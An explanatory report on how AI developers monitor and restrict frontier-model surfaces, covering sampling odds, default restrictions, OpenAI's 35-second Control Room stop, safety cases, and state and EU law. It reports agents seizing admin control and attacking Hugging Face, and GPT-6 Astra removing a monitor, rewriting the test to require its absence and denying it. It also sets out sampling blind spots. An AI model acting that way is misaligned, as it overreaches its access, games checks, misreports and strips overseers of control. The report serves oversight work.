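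OpenAI now describes its coverage mostly in words. In an October 29 post, it said it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It said it also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most workloads for models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. In November, OpenAI said it monitored most places where its frontier models run, inside and outside the company, and every internal use that involves tools.

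Unlike a single percentage, this identifies which models and activities have full coverage. "Most workloads" is harder to interpret. If each workload counts once, a company could monitor nine small jobs, leave out one enormous one and still cover most of its workloads.

Scrutiny also varies. The model reviewer reads all activity from Codex and, as NDTV Profit reports, from the most advanced training runs, but for much of the other traffic it reads only what the probes flag plus the random 5%. All of this traffic counts as monitored, but reading everything provides much stronger evidence.

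Measured coverage also depends on the unit. Suppose a company monitors 999 short conversations of 2,000 tokens each and misses one agent's run of 2 million tokens. It has covered 99.9% of conversations but only about half the tokens. Both figures are correct, so a published percentage should come with its unit, total and date, and a note on whether it counts eligible or reviewed activity.

### What a 0.2% sample can find

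Anthropic publishes sampling rates for its internal monitoring but no overall coverage percentage. It describes two monitors that cover most internal users. The first reads only the model's output, including every answer with extended reasoning from the most common agent software and 5% of other answers with extended reasoning that show signs of tool use. The second also reads the prompt, and it reviews everything the first flags plus random samples of other traffic. According to rud.is, the August report gives the same rates.

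If a monitor samples 0.2% of transcripts at random, each has a 99.8% chance of being left out. The chance of sampling at least one of *n* transcripts is therefore 1 − 0.998ⁿ. The table applies the same calculation to all the published rates.

| Traffic | Sampled | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 | At least one of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions through the most common agent software | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
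| Other answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| All traffic, as an additional sample | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

If a monitor reads 0.2% of transcripts, a behavior has to occur in about 350 of them before the monitor has an even chance of reading one, and in about 1,500 before the chance reaches 95%. This sampling rate is fairly good for discovering a behavior that recurs across thousands of tasks, but it gives almost no protection against a single serious act. The monitor can also fail to recognize the behavior in a transcript it reads. If it recognizes 80% of cases, the chance of catching at least one falls from 18% to 15% when the behavior occurs in 100 transcripts, and from 86% to 80% when it occurs in 1,000.

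Anthropic's cyber incidents all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%, as rud.is points out. If each of the three evaluation incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July had filled one transcript, the monitor would have had about a 0.6% chance of sampling at least one. Anthropic found them only when it went back through its stored transcripts. It logs all reinforcement learning attempts and most evaluations, though this monitoring leaves out most of both. Keeping records of unsampled traffic is therefore worthwhile, though it didn't shorten the delay in finding these incidents.

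Coverage is simplest to calculate if the monitor samples whole transcripts. If it samples individual requests, a long task has more chances of being sampled. The 25% rate applies to individual requests, and Anthropic says it covers the majority of prompts from the most common agent software because most transcripts contain many actions. With this method, it also matters when the harmful action happens. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests and does something harmful at the 40th. At a 0.2% sampling rate, the chance of sampling at least one of the 50 is about 10%, but only the last 11 could contain the harmful action, and the chance of sampling at least one of those is about 2%.

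The 0.2% rate may be out of date, since Anthropic later extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. Raising the rate to 2% would increase the chance of sampling at least one of 100 transcripts from 18% to 87%. It would also produce about ten times as much sampled traffic to analyze and probably many more alerts. Anthropic's researchers were manually reviewing only about 50 cases a week, so they would need better filtering or more reviewers.

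A company can also get more from the same number of reviews by choosing where to sample. Suppose it can review 2,000 of a million transcripts, and 10,000 come from agents with internet access. A uniform sample would include about 20 of those. If the company used half its reviews on them, it would read 1,000, or 10%, while the rate for everything else would fall from 0.2% to about 0.1%. It should still sample the rest at random, because its inventory may be wrong about which agents can reach the internet.

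## Default restrictions before a monitor covers a surface

An inventory will probably always miss some surfaces, and connecting a monitor to a newly found one takes time. A company therefore has to decide what people and agents may do on a surface before anyone has shown that a monitor works there. It can do this in advance by setting a default restriction, a limit that applies automatically until someone shows that the monitor works.

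### Default deny

The strictest policy is default deny, under which nothing runs unless somebody has permitted it, whereas default allow lets everything run unless somebody has forbidden it. The two differ most for surfaces that nobody has thought about. Under default allow, a forgotten experiment keeps running unmonitored until the security team happens to find it. Under default deny, its owner has to ask for permission to run it, so the team learns about a surface that its searches had missed.

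OpenAI did something close to this after the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused frontier models in its research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. On August 18, about four weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, a significant number of workloads were still paused.

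### Failing closed and failing open

Requiring permission to start doesn't protect against the monitor breaking later. A system fails closed if work stops when its monitor is missing or broken, and fails open if the work continues unmonitored.

A monitor that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 50 minutes a week. A surface that fails closed stops during that time and the company loses the work, while one that fails open lets agents run unmonitored. Failing open is clearly better for a chatbot that answers questions about a shop's opening hours, but for an agent that can change live systems, the lost work is usually the smaller problem.

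This comparison assumes that somebody notices the outage, but often nobody does when a system fails open. A fault at OpenAI lasted from May to July, and METR thought it had left a tenth of eligible Codex traffic unreviewed. Anthropic's contractor chats ran for eleven months without their biological-weapons classifiers. If those systems had failed closed, work would have stopped and people would probably have complained the same day. Faster detection is a better argument for failing closed than the harm prevented during a short outage.

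A default restriction works only if the system requires positive evidence that the monitor is working. A crash is easy to detect, but a monitor with the wrong settings can run normally and never flag anything. Before letting work continue, the system could require a record of a completed review for each request, or a recent planted test that raised an alert.

An after-the-fact monitor can also fail closed, with a delay. For example, the system could stop jobs once reviews fall more than 30 minutes behind. A brief fault would then not interrupt jobs, and a longer one would leave only about half an hour of activity unreviewed.

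Failing closed is a poor choice when stopping the agent is dangerous. Hugging Face's own AI helped it detect the July breach, and a monitor fault that shut down such a system during an attack would help the attackers. If the monitor fails, a company could instead limit a defensive agent's access, for example to read-only, so that it can still raise the alarm.

### Restrictions that need no monitor

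A company can open a surface partially by choosing from several simple limits. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report on industry practice, lists user verification, tiered access, staged deployment, and permissions and sandboxing as common ways to control access. The table starts with the strictest limit.

| Restriction | Harm it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the surface | Everything that could go wrong there | All of its benefits |
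| Offer only weaker models | Harm that takes the strongest model's skill | Worse results; some tasks fail |
| Cut internet access | Attacks on outside systems and leaks to outsiders | Agents can't look things up or download software |
| Permit listed tools only | Harm through a tool nobody has reviewed | Each new tool waits for a review |
| Allow only reading | Deleted or altered data | A person has to make the changes |
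| Admit only vetted users | Misuse by strangers | Legitimate newcomers wait or give up |
| Cap the volume | Misuse at scale; one mistake repeated thousands of times | Large legitimate jobs take longer |
| Require human approval | Actions that the approver recognizes as wrong | Delay, and a great deal of attention |
| Log everything and review it later | Repeats of harm that has already happened | Storage, privacy and reviewers' time |

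The order is only rough, since a cap of ten requests a day would stop more work than many lists of permitted tools.

A developer can withhold a whole model. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. If the model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. OpenAI has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But withholding a model from customers doesn't remove the risk inside the company. No customer had access to the research model that did most of the damage in July.

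A limit on model strength works best against harm that takes skill, such as breaking into a well-defended network. It does much less against accidents, because a weak model can delete a folder as easily as a strong one. OpenAI's August monitoring rule used such a limit for training and evaluations with tools, allowing only models less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol to run without the new monitoring. The short list of models that customers can fine-tune has a similar effect.

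Cutting internet access protects outsiders but not the company's own systems. In July, agents gained administrator control of a service inside OpenAI, and they could have damaged it without any outside connection. Read-only access protects those systems from changes, but an agent may still be able to leak the records it reads. The two limits are therefore more useful together.

A list of permitted tools is default deny applied to tools. It should name the version that somebody reviewed.

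Vetting users mainly prevents misuse. OpenAI said in September that it would limit GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, which makes sense for abilities that criminals would value. Vetting users, like vetting employees, gives much less protection against misalignment.

A volume cap can put a firm upper limit on losses without anyone having to judge each action. If the online shop's refund agent can issue at most 50 refunds a day of up to $200 each, the shop can't lose more than $10,000 a day on refunds, even if every one is wrong. The cap works because the size of each refund is limited too. A cap of 50 database commands a day would offer little protection if one command could delete the database.

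Human approval is near the bottom of the table because people in Anthropic's and Yan's studies approved so many bad actions. Logging is the loosest restriction because it doesn't stop a bad action the first time it happens. It is still worth combining with every other limit, because without records nobody can check whether the limit worked.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing controls both separately and together. Separate tests make it easier to find which control is weak. Tests of the whole system can reveal weaknesses that appear only when controls interact, for example if a permitted tool fetches web pages for an agent without direct internet access.

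### Training and testing without the internet

OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access. It trains them in sandboxes that limit the model's privileges, inside virtual machines isolated from the underlying computer, and cuts the entire cluster off from the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* dates the change to October 1, when training of the most powerful models resumed after an incident in September. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that the halt lasted 11 days.

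OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from, because it had believed its earlier environments were isolated too. But a model used as a tester, like one used as a monitor, may not report weaknesses that a similar model could exploit, so OpenAI still needs human testers and network logs.

Anthropic has shut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. The three incidents it disclosed in July happened in an environment run by another company, so a rule for internal evaluations would prevent a repeat only if Anthropic also imposed it on outside partners.

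It is much harder to keep a model cut off once employees start using it for practical work. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's staff can give models access to more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The company then relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring. A model can therefore go from no internet access to a lot of it in a single step, so the safety review OpenAI requires before that step is particularly important.

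### Safety cases for workloads

OpenAI's rules about safety cases became stricter over the autumn, though they are less strict than they may seem. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

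Under its October plan, OpenAI would require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload and automatically terminate any workloads that fell short, according to Help Net Security. In November, *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported that every research workload that runs a model as an agent already needed a safety case approved by OpenAI. This requirement is narrower than the October plan, which includes workloads without agents. An approved safety case may also have to cover less than a monitoring safety case would, or meet a lower standard than the one OpenAI hopes to reach eventually.

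| Rule | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet | In force |
| OpenAI requires an approved safety case for research with agents | In force |
| OpenAI requires a monitoring safety case for every category of workload and terminates those that fall short | Announced in October |
| OpenAI can stop any research job's model output within 35 seconds | In force |
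| OpenAI's frontier research stops if the stop control breaks | In force |
| OpenAI's other research stops if the stop control breaks | Announced on November 9 for the following days |
| OpenAI can stop model output instantly | A goal |
| OpenAI limits Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group | Announced in September, before the model's release |
| Anthropic runs internal evaluations without live internet | In force |

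The evidence that these restrictions are in force comes mostly from the companies themselves. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, one of which, Transluce, will receive safety case documents. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor could check this fairly simply by randomly sampling running jobs and asking to see the approved safety case for each.

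### The 35-second stop

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and can stop them. Each job gets an identifier from Control Room when it starts and includes it in every request for model output. The inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks with Control Room before answering. If a person or a monitor has ordered a job to stop, every engine rejects further requests from that job, whichever model it requests.

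The engines keep recent approvals for a short time because checking every request would create too much traffic, so a job can continue to receive output for up to 35 seconds after the order.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the research process may keep running, although it can't get more output from the model. A program that an agent had already started might therefore keep running too. Staff may also need to shut down the machine or revoke the credentials the agent was using to contain the damage.

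The 35 seconds also begin only when Control Room receives the order, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. During the September training incident, the monitor and the person on call both responded quickly, but the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and that staff were confused about whether they should stop it.

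Control Room could have helped with the failed automatic stop, but it would have made almost no difference to the confusion, since saving a few minutes on the stop matters little if the decision takes two hours. The run lasted five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule gave staff to clear a highest-priority alert, so either the alert had a lower priority or staff didn't follow the rule. The automatic halt that OpenAI was still working on in October would pause a run while staff resolved such confusion.

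If Control Room breaks or somebody disables it, the engines reject all requests until it works again. But if the misalignment monitor crashed while Control Room was working normally, the engines would keep approving requests unless the crash triggered a stop order.

### Why a shared layer holds better than each team's own switch

Diario TI reports that OpenAI put its stop function in the small number of centrally managed routes that carry all research inference, instead of asking every research team to build one into its own software, because many different teams write that software and change it often. A stop function in the central routes still works if an experiment's own code is faulty.

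Suppose 200 teams each have to switch on a safeguard, and each has a 99% chance of doing it correctly. On average, two teams will get it wrong, and the chance that all 200 get it right is about 13%, assuming their mistakes are independent. With a shared layer, one group has to get it right once. A mistake by that group affects everybody, but the company can test one system far more thoroughly than 200.

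Agents that write code make the team-by-team approach even weaker. When GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor in October, it also replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent, according to Help Net Security. A team that relied on the new test would have seen unmonitored software pass. If the inference engines had rejected any job without a working monitor, the new software would have received no output from the model, whatever its tests required.

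A shared layer can still have gaps. Somebody could start an inference engine that doesn't consult Control Room, so OpenAI continuously searches for unconnected engines. Control Room also covers only research infrastructure. OpenAI says its systems for serving customers are already more centralized and can take down a deployed model quickly, but it doesn't say how quickly.

Where to enforce a restriction depends on what it limits. An inference engine can block a job from using a model, but it can't detect whether a tool has deleted a file. The network is a better place to cut off internet access, and the outside service can enforce read-only access through the credential. In each case, the work has to pass through a point that the team and its agents can't change. A company that buys access to models can create such a point by keeping the API keys in a central gateway and never giving them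 to individual teams.

### Choosing between opening, restricting and closing

Suppose a company is deciding what to do with a new surface that has no monitor. The units below are invented and could stand for thousands of dollars a week.

| Choice | Yield | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open it fully | 100 | 150 | −50 |
| Open a restricted version | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Close it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

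The restricted version is best because it gives up 30 units of yield to avoid 120 units of harm. Closing the surface is better than opening it fully, but worse than restricting it, because the restricted service is worth having.

The harm estimates could be badly wrong, so suppose the true harm is *k* times the estimate for both versions. Full opening is worth 100 − 150*k* and the restricted version 70 − 30*k*. Full opening is the best choice only if *k* is below 0.25, and closure only if *k* is above about 2.3, so the restricted version is still best if the true harm is half or twice the estimate.

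With the same numbers, if less than a quarter of the harm falls on the company and it ignores the harm to others, full opening looks like the best choice to the company even though it is the worst for everyone together.

Rare disasters make the choice much less certain. Suppose 20 of the restricted version's 30 weekly units of harm come from everyday mistakes, and the other 10 come from a 1 in 1,000 chance each week of a disaster that would cause 10,000 units of harm. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm rises to 120 units and the restricted version does 50 units more harm than good each week, so the company should close the surface. At 1 in 200, offering the restricted version and closing the surface are equally good.

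The company can't quickly learn the chance of a disaster from experience. Twenty weeks without one would be 98% likely if the weekly chance were 1 in 1,000 and 90% likely if it were 1 in 200, so a quiet record would barely help the company distinguish between the two. It has to estimate the chance from other evidence, such as what the agent can reach and how often it has tried to exceed its instructions.

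Suppose a monitor will be ready in four weeks. Closing the surface until then is 160 units worse than running the restricted version if the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, but 200 units better if the chance is 1 in 100. A company that considers the two equally likely should keep the surface closed until the monitor is ready, since that is better by 20 units on average.

Comparing options by their average outcome also treats a disaster as a loss the company can recover from. A weekly chance of 1 in 1,000 adds up to about 5% over a year. That might be acceptable for a costly outage, but perhaps not for the theft of a model's weights, which nobody can reverse. By contrast, a company that closes a surface can reopen it the next week. For irreversible harm, the company should therefore set the highest chance it will accept and choose the most valuable option within that limit. If the limit were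 1% a year, the restricted version would exceed it despite having the best average, and the company would have to tighten the restrictions or close the surface.

### Exceptions that expire

Some teams will have a good reason to work outside a default restriction. For instance, a security researcher may need live internet access to study a new kind of attack. These exceptions tend to outlast the need for them, because the person who asked for one gains nothing by giving it up.

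Suppose a company grants five exceptions a month. If nobody removes them, 120 are in force after two years. If each expires after a month and the company renews half of those, the number levels off at about ten. Reviewers can check ten exceptions properly every month, but they would struggle with 120.

An exception should therefore name an owner, the model, the tools and an end date, and the restriction should return automatically on that date. The exception should end early if the team changes the model, adds a tool or gives the agent wider permissions, since the approval was based on the earlier setup. Someone outside the team should decide on renewals. If the setting that disabled the classifiers on Anthropic's contractor chats had expired every month, Anthropic would have had about ten chances to notice the problem, because someone would have had to request each renewal.

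Repeated renewals can also show that the rule is wrong. If most teams need the same exception every month, the company should probably review that kind of work once and change the default for everyone.

### What should lift a restriction

Lifting a restriction as soon as a monitor is running can be a mistake, as the invented surface shows. Suppose the monitor prevents 61% of the harm, the rate at which the monitoring system in the earlier example detected harmful actions. Full opening would then be worth 100 − 58.5 = 41.5, slightly more than the restricted version was worth without a monitor. But the monitor would also raise the value of the restricted version, to 58.3. Full opening becomes the better choice only when the monitor prevents more than 75% of the harm.

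The 75% threshold leaves out the computing power the monitor needs, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of that used by the inference it monitors, although the figure varies a lot between workloads. Opening a surface fully usually creates more activity to monitor, so the true threshold is probably somewhat higher.

The company also needs evidence from the surface itself, such as the coverage, planted tests and response hours in its inventory entry.

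A clean record under the restriction is weaker evidence than it looks. If 300 restricted runs cause no serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. Read-only runs also provide no direct evidence of what the agent would do if it could make changes.

OpenAI replayed failures before it restored limited access to its long-running model. It acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat the same action in a replay, because its behavior is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A single clean replay could therefore be luck. If the model repeats a harmful action half the time, five independent replays would all be clean only about 3% of the time, so the test is well worth repeating.

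OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the model's new safeguards conservative and later adjusted them to interrupt less legitimate work. This order is sensible as long as the company repeats the replays after each adjustment. Otherwise, the evidence that justified restoring access applies to a stricter system than the one in use.

An outside test would be more convincing than the company's own, particularly when the company wants to lift the restriction. According to thezvi, OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitors but haven't settled what it will cover.

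### Objections to restricting first

Delay is the best-documented drawback. OpenAI says its stricter security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its November post acknowledges that the new requirements also slow releases. Some of this delay probably came from adding controls to work already under way. A new workload that starts with the restrictions in place doesn't need to stop and move to another environment, which would reduce the delay but not remove it. A developer whose competitors accept no such limits has reason to worry about the delay that remains.

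The delay can also hold up safety research, which often needs the most capable models. OpenAI dealt with this by moving safety and alignment workloads to its new environments first. Another difficulty is that some dangerous behavior appears only in real use. OpenAI's earlier evaluations hadn't revealed the long-running model's failures, and the company found them during limited, monitored use. This is a strong argument against keeping a surface closed for long, but it favors opening the surface with restrictions rather than fully.

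Strict rules may also push employees toward tools the company hasn't listed. In the invented example, the restriction removes work that would have yielded 30 units of value and caused 120 units of harm. If a third of that work moves to an unlisted tool with the same risks, the restricted version's net value falls from 40 to 10. If all of it moves, the net value returns to −50 and the company no longer knows where the work is happening. Employees can't easily take a developer's internal models elsewhere if every request passes through shared infrastructure, but they can open an outside chatbot in a browser. How often this happens is unclear, because employees who do it have little reason to report it. A company can make it less likely by reviewing requests within a day or two and by offering a restricted version that is good enough for most work.

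False alarms are a bigger problem for automatic stops than for fixed limits, because fixed limits don't depend on judging whether an action looks suspicious. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Without these figures, people outside the company can't tell how much legitimate work the system interrupts.

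A false alarm does much less harm when the work can easily resume. OpenAI warns API customers that it has no general way to resume a conversation that its misalignment monitor has stopped, so a false alarm late in a long task can waste hours. If a job saves its progress regularly and can continue once a person has cleared the alert, the company can reasonably stop it on much weaker evidence.

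## What laws and company policies require

Developers voluntarily adopted most of the controls described so far and could drop many without breaking any law. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now regulate the most capable models, but whether a rule applies to a particular surface often depends on how the law defines one word.

### What counts as deployment

California's SB 53 defines deployment more narrowly than everyday speech, in which a company deploys a model when people start working with it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software," unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which sets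 out the final form of the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost the same words. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of their duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

Under this definition, a chat app, an API and a fine-tuning service are all deployments, but agents used internally by staff and training runs are not. The exception for development could also exclude surfaces that many outsiders use. If the 50,000 people with access to Anthropic's unfiltered contractor route were mainly helping to develop its models, that route wasn't a deployment either.

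The definition matters most for transparency reports, which a developer must publish when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A model that only staff use never needs a report. Connecting a tool to a model already on sale, or opening the model to fine-tuning, probably doesn't require a new report either, because neither modifies the model. Stix and colleagues found that "deploy" in most earlier laws and bills could include internal use, but these three definitions are hard to read that way. The states instead deal with internal use through separate duties.

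Under the EU AI Act, a company places a system or model on the market when it first supplies it commercially in the EU. Putting into service includes supply "for own use", but *Article 3* applies this term only to AI systems, not to models on their own. This limit matters because the duties aimed at frontier developers apply to general-purpose models.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) connects the two terms through Recital 97 of the Act. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal agent is a model combined with tools and access to company systems, so most serious internal use would be covered. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think that speeding up commercial model development shouldn't qualify.

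Kwon and Casper's reading is plausible but uncertain, because it relies on a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but isn't itself binding. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that tidies an internal wiki probably isn't essential to a product, but one that helps train the next commercial model probably is. Kwon and Casper also wrote before the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July.

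### Testing the three gaps against the texts

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the California and New York laws and a proposed federal bill. They argue that internal systems can escape oversight because the laws are unclear about what they cover, the laws require checks at fixed points while the systems keep changing, and regulators can't find out for themselves what a company is running.

Their main example of unclear coverage is that the California and New York laws refer to using a model "extensively internally" without defining "extensively". This omission matters less than they suggest, because only one duty uses the phrase. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it reviews its risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. Two other duties cover internal use at any level. The framework must also describe how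 the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and the developer must send summaries of its assessments of that risk to the state.

The federal bill, introduced in September 2025, has a more serious gap because its ban on deployment by developers that don't comply would not cover a model that stayed inside the company. The bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. Developers would still have to hand over code and weights on request.

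To show why fixed checks are inadequate, Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company may never have made a change it considered large enough to disclose. This concern applies to the state laws, because each developer describes its own method of deciding when a model has changed enough to require disclosure.

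The reporting schedule is also looser than Kwon and Casper imply by calling the internal-use summaries quarterly. Three months is only the default. A California developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while New York and Illinois have to agree to a change. The duty applies to "any assessment", so a developer that made no new assessment during the period may have nothing to send.

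The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, lists access to additional tools among the changes that can require an updated report on a model. Letting a calendar assistant send email could therefore trigger a review. But the provider decides whether a change is material, and it might judge each of a series of small additions too minor to count.

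The texts support the third argument most strongly. California and New York receive summaries of internal risk assessments but not the test results behind them, and neither law gives the state a way to verify the summaries. A California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers also removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, so outside researchers can't check them either.

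New York and Illinois both prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's owners, offices and contacts, so the states will know which companies to ask about deployment surfaces. It doesn't have to name the company's models or surfaces.

Kwon and Casper are less consistent about what European regulators will receive. They say that detailed model reports don't cover internal-only systems because a developer must submit these reports only when it places a model on the market. But they argue elsewhere that Recital 97 treats an internally used model as placed on the market, in which case the developer should have to submit a report on it. Regulators will have to settle which reading is right.

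### Would the 2026 incidents have been reportable?

All three state laws require developers to report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. The definition is narrow because most categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

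Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage on that scale from the July attack on Hugging Face, so it would probably have to qualify as deception to be reportable. The October case, in which GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor and then denied doing so, fits that description better. OpenAI could still reasonably argue that a faulty software migration didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The law might therefore not require a report on the October case, even though the law is meant to reveal monitoring failures and this is one of the clearest examples.

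Employees could fill part of this gap, which is why Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer without those duties who notices that a monitor is switched off may not qualify, although Illinois's general whistleblower law still applies to other employees. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

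### Illinois's annual audit

The Illinois law, passed after Kwon and Casper's paper was published, partly addresses their complaint that nobody verifies what companies tell regulators. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to expertise in frontier model safety and can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay can't depend on the result. The developer must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on site. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

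California considered a similar rule. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law requires developers only to describe how they use third parties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a "self-described policy commitment".

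How much Illinois's audit reveals about monitoring will depend on what the developer has promised in its framework. If the developer promised to review all internal agent traffic, an auditor can compare the monitor's logs with total traffic and might find a fault like the one in OpenAI's Codex monitoring. If it promised only "appropriate monitoring", the auditor has little to test. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, which should help, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of coverage.

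New York and Illinois can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. The incentive is fairly weak, since the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue. California's lawmakers cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill.

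### Who is responsible for a fine-tuned model?

In the EU, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's general-purpose AI model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accompanied these duties, which began to apply in August 2025.

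The Commission uses computing power as a proxy for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a company that can't find out or estimate the computing power used to train the original model should use a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other model.

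Hardly any customer of a fine-tuning API will come close to the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token. A customer who trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens therefore uses 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold for a model with systemic risk is more than 500,000 times as high. The 2023 experiment that overrode safeguards with ten examples would have used far fewer operations than this customer.

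The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who has to write documentation, because a firm that sorts letters shouldn't need to produce the same paperwork as a frontier developer. But it is a very poor measure of danger, because removing a model's restraint takes almost no computing, even though a large amount can add abilities.

A customer that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, unless the original model carries systemic risk. In that case, the customer must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) says that fine-tuning by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model, however much computing it uses.

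It is less clear who must assess a customer's version below the threshold. The customer has no duties as a provider, and the original provider could argue that the customer made the changes. It would make more sense to give this duty to the original provider, which runs the training job, can test the result and can see how the customer uses it. The California and New York laws don't settle the matter either, because they define a developer by the computing power it has used itself and so don't cover an ordinary fine-tuning customer.

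### Inventory, monitor, restriction or report

| Law | Inventory | Monitor | Restriction | Reports and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No list of surfaces | The provider chooses how to reduce systemic risk | The provider defines the risk it will accept | Framework, model reports, serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | None | Only if the developer's framework promises one | Only if the framework promises one | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incidents |
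| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | List of developers only | As in California | As in California, plus no frontier model without a disclosure statement | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | List of developers only, from 2027 | As in California | As in New York | As in California, plus an annual audit from 2028 |

The dates for New York come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, which reports that the governor signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026. The federal duty to list AI uses doesn't count toward the inventory column because it applies to government agencies, not developers.

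The state laws require a large developer to implement and comply with its own framework. In California, a company that promised in its framework to monitor every internal agent would therefore be legally required to do so, but a company that never made the promise would not.

### When company frameworks call for a new review

Developers must follow their own frameworks. If a framework requires a new safeguard review when the company adds a tool, opens access to fine-tuning or starts using a model internally, the company must carry out that review.

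The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to covering fine-tuning, new tools and internal use. It applies to significant changes in how the company offers an existing model if they make earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards out of date, and it lists enabling fine-tuning as an example. A major new tool could qualify too, though a single calendar connector probably wouldn't. The framework also covers significant agents used only inside the company if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. OpenAI's newer requirement of a safety case for research with agents is stricter because it applies even when an agent is no more capable than the last.

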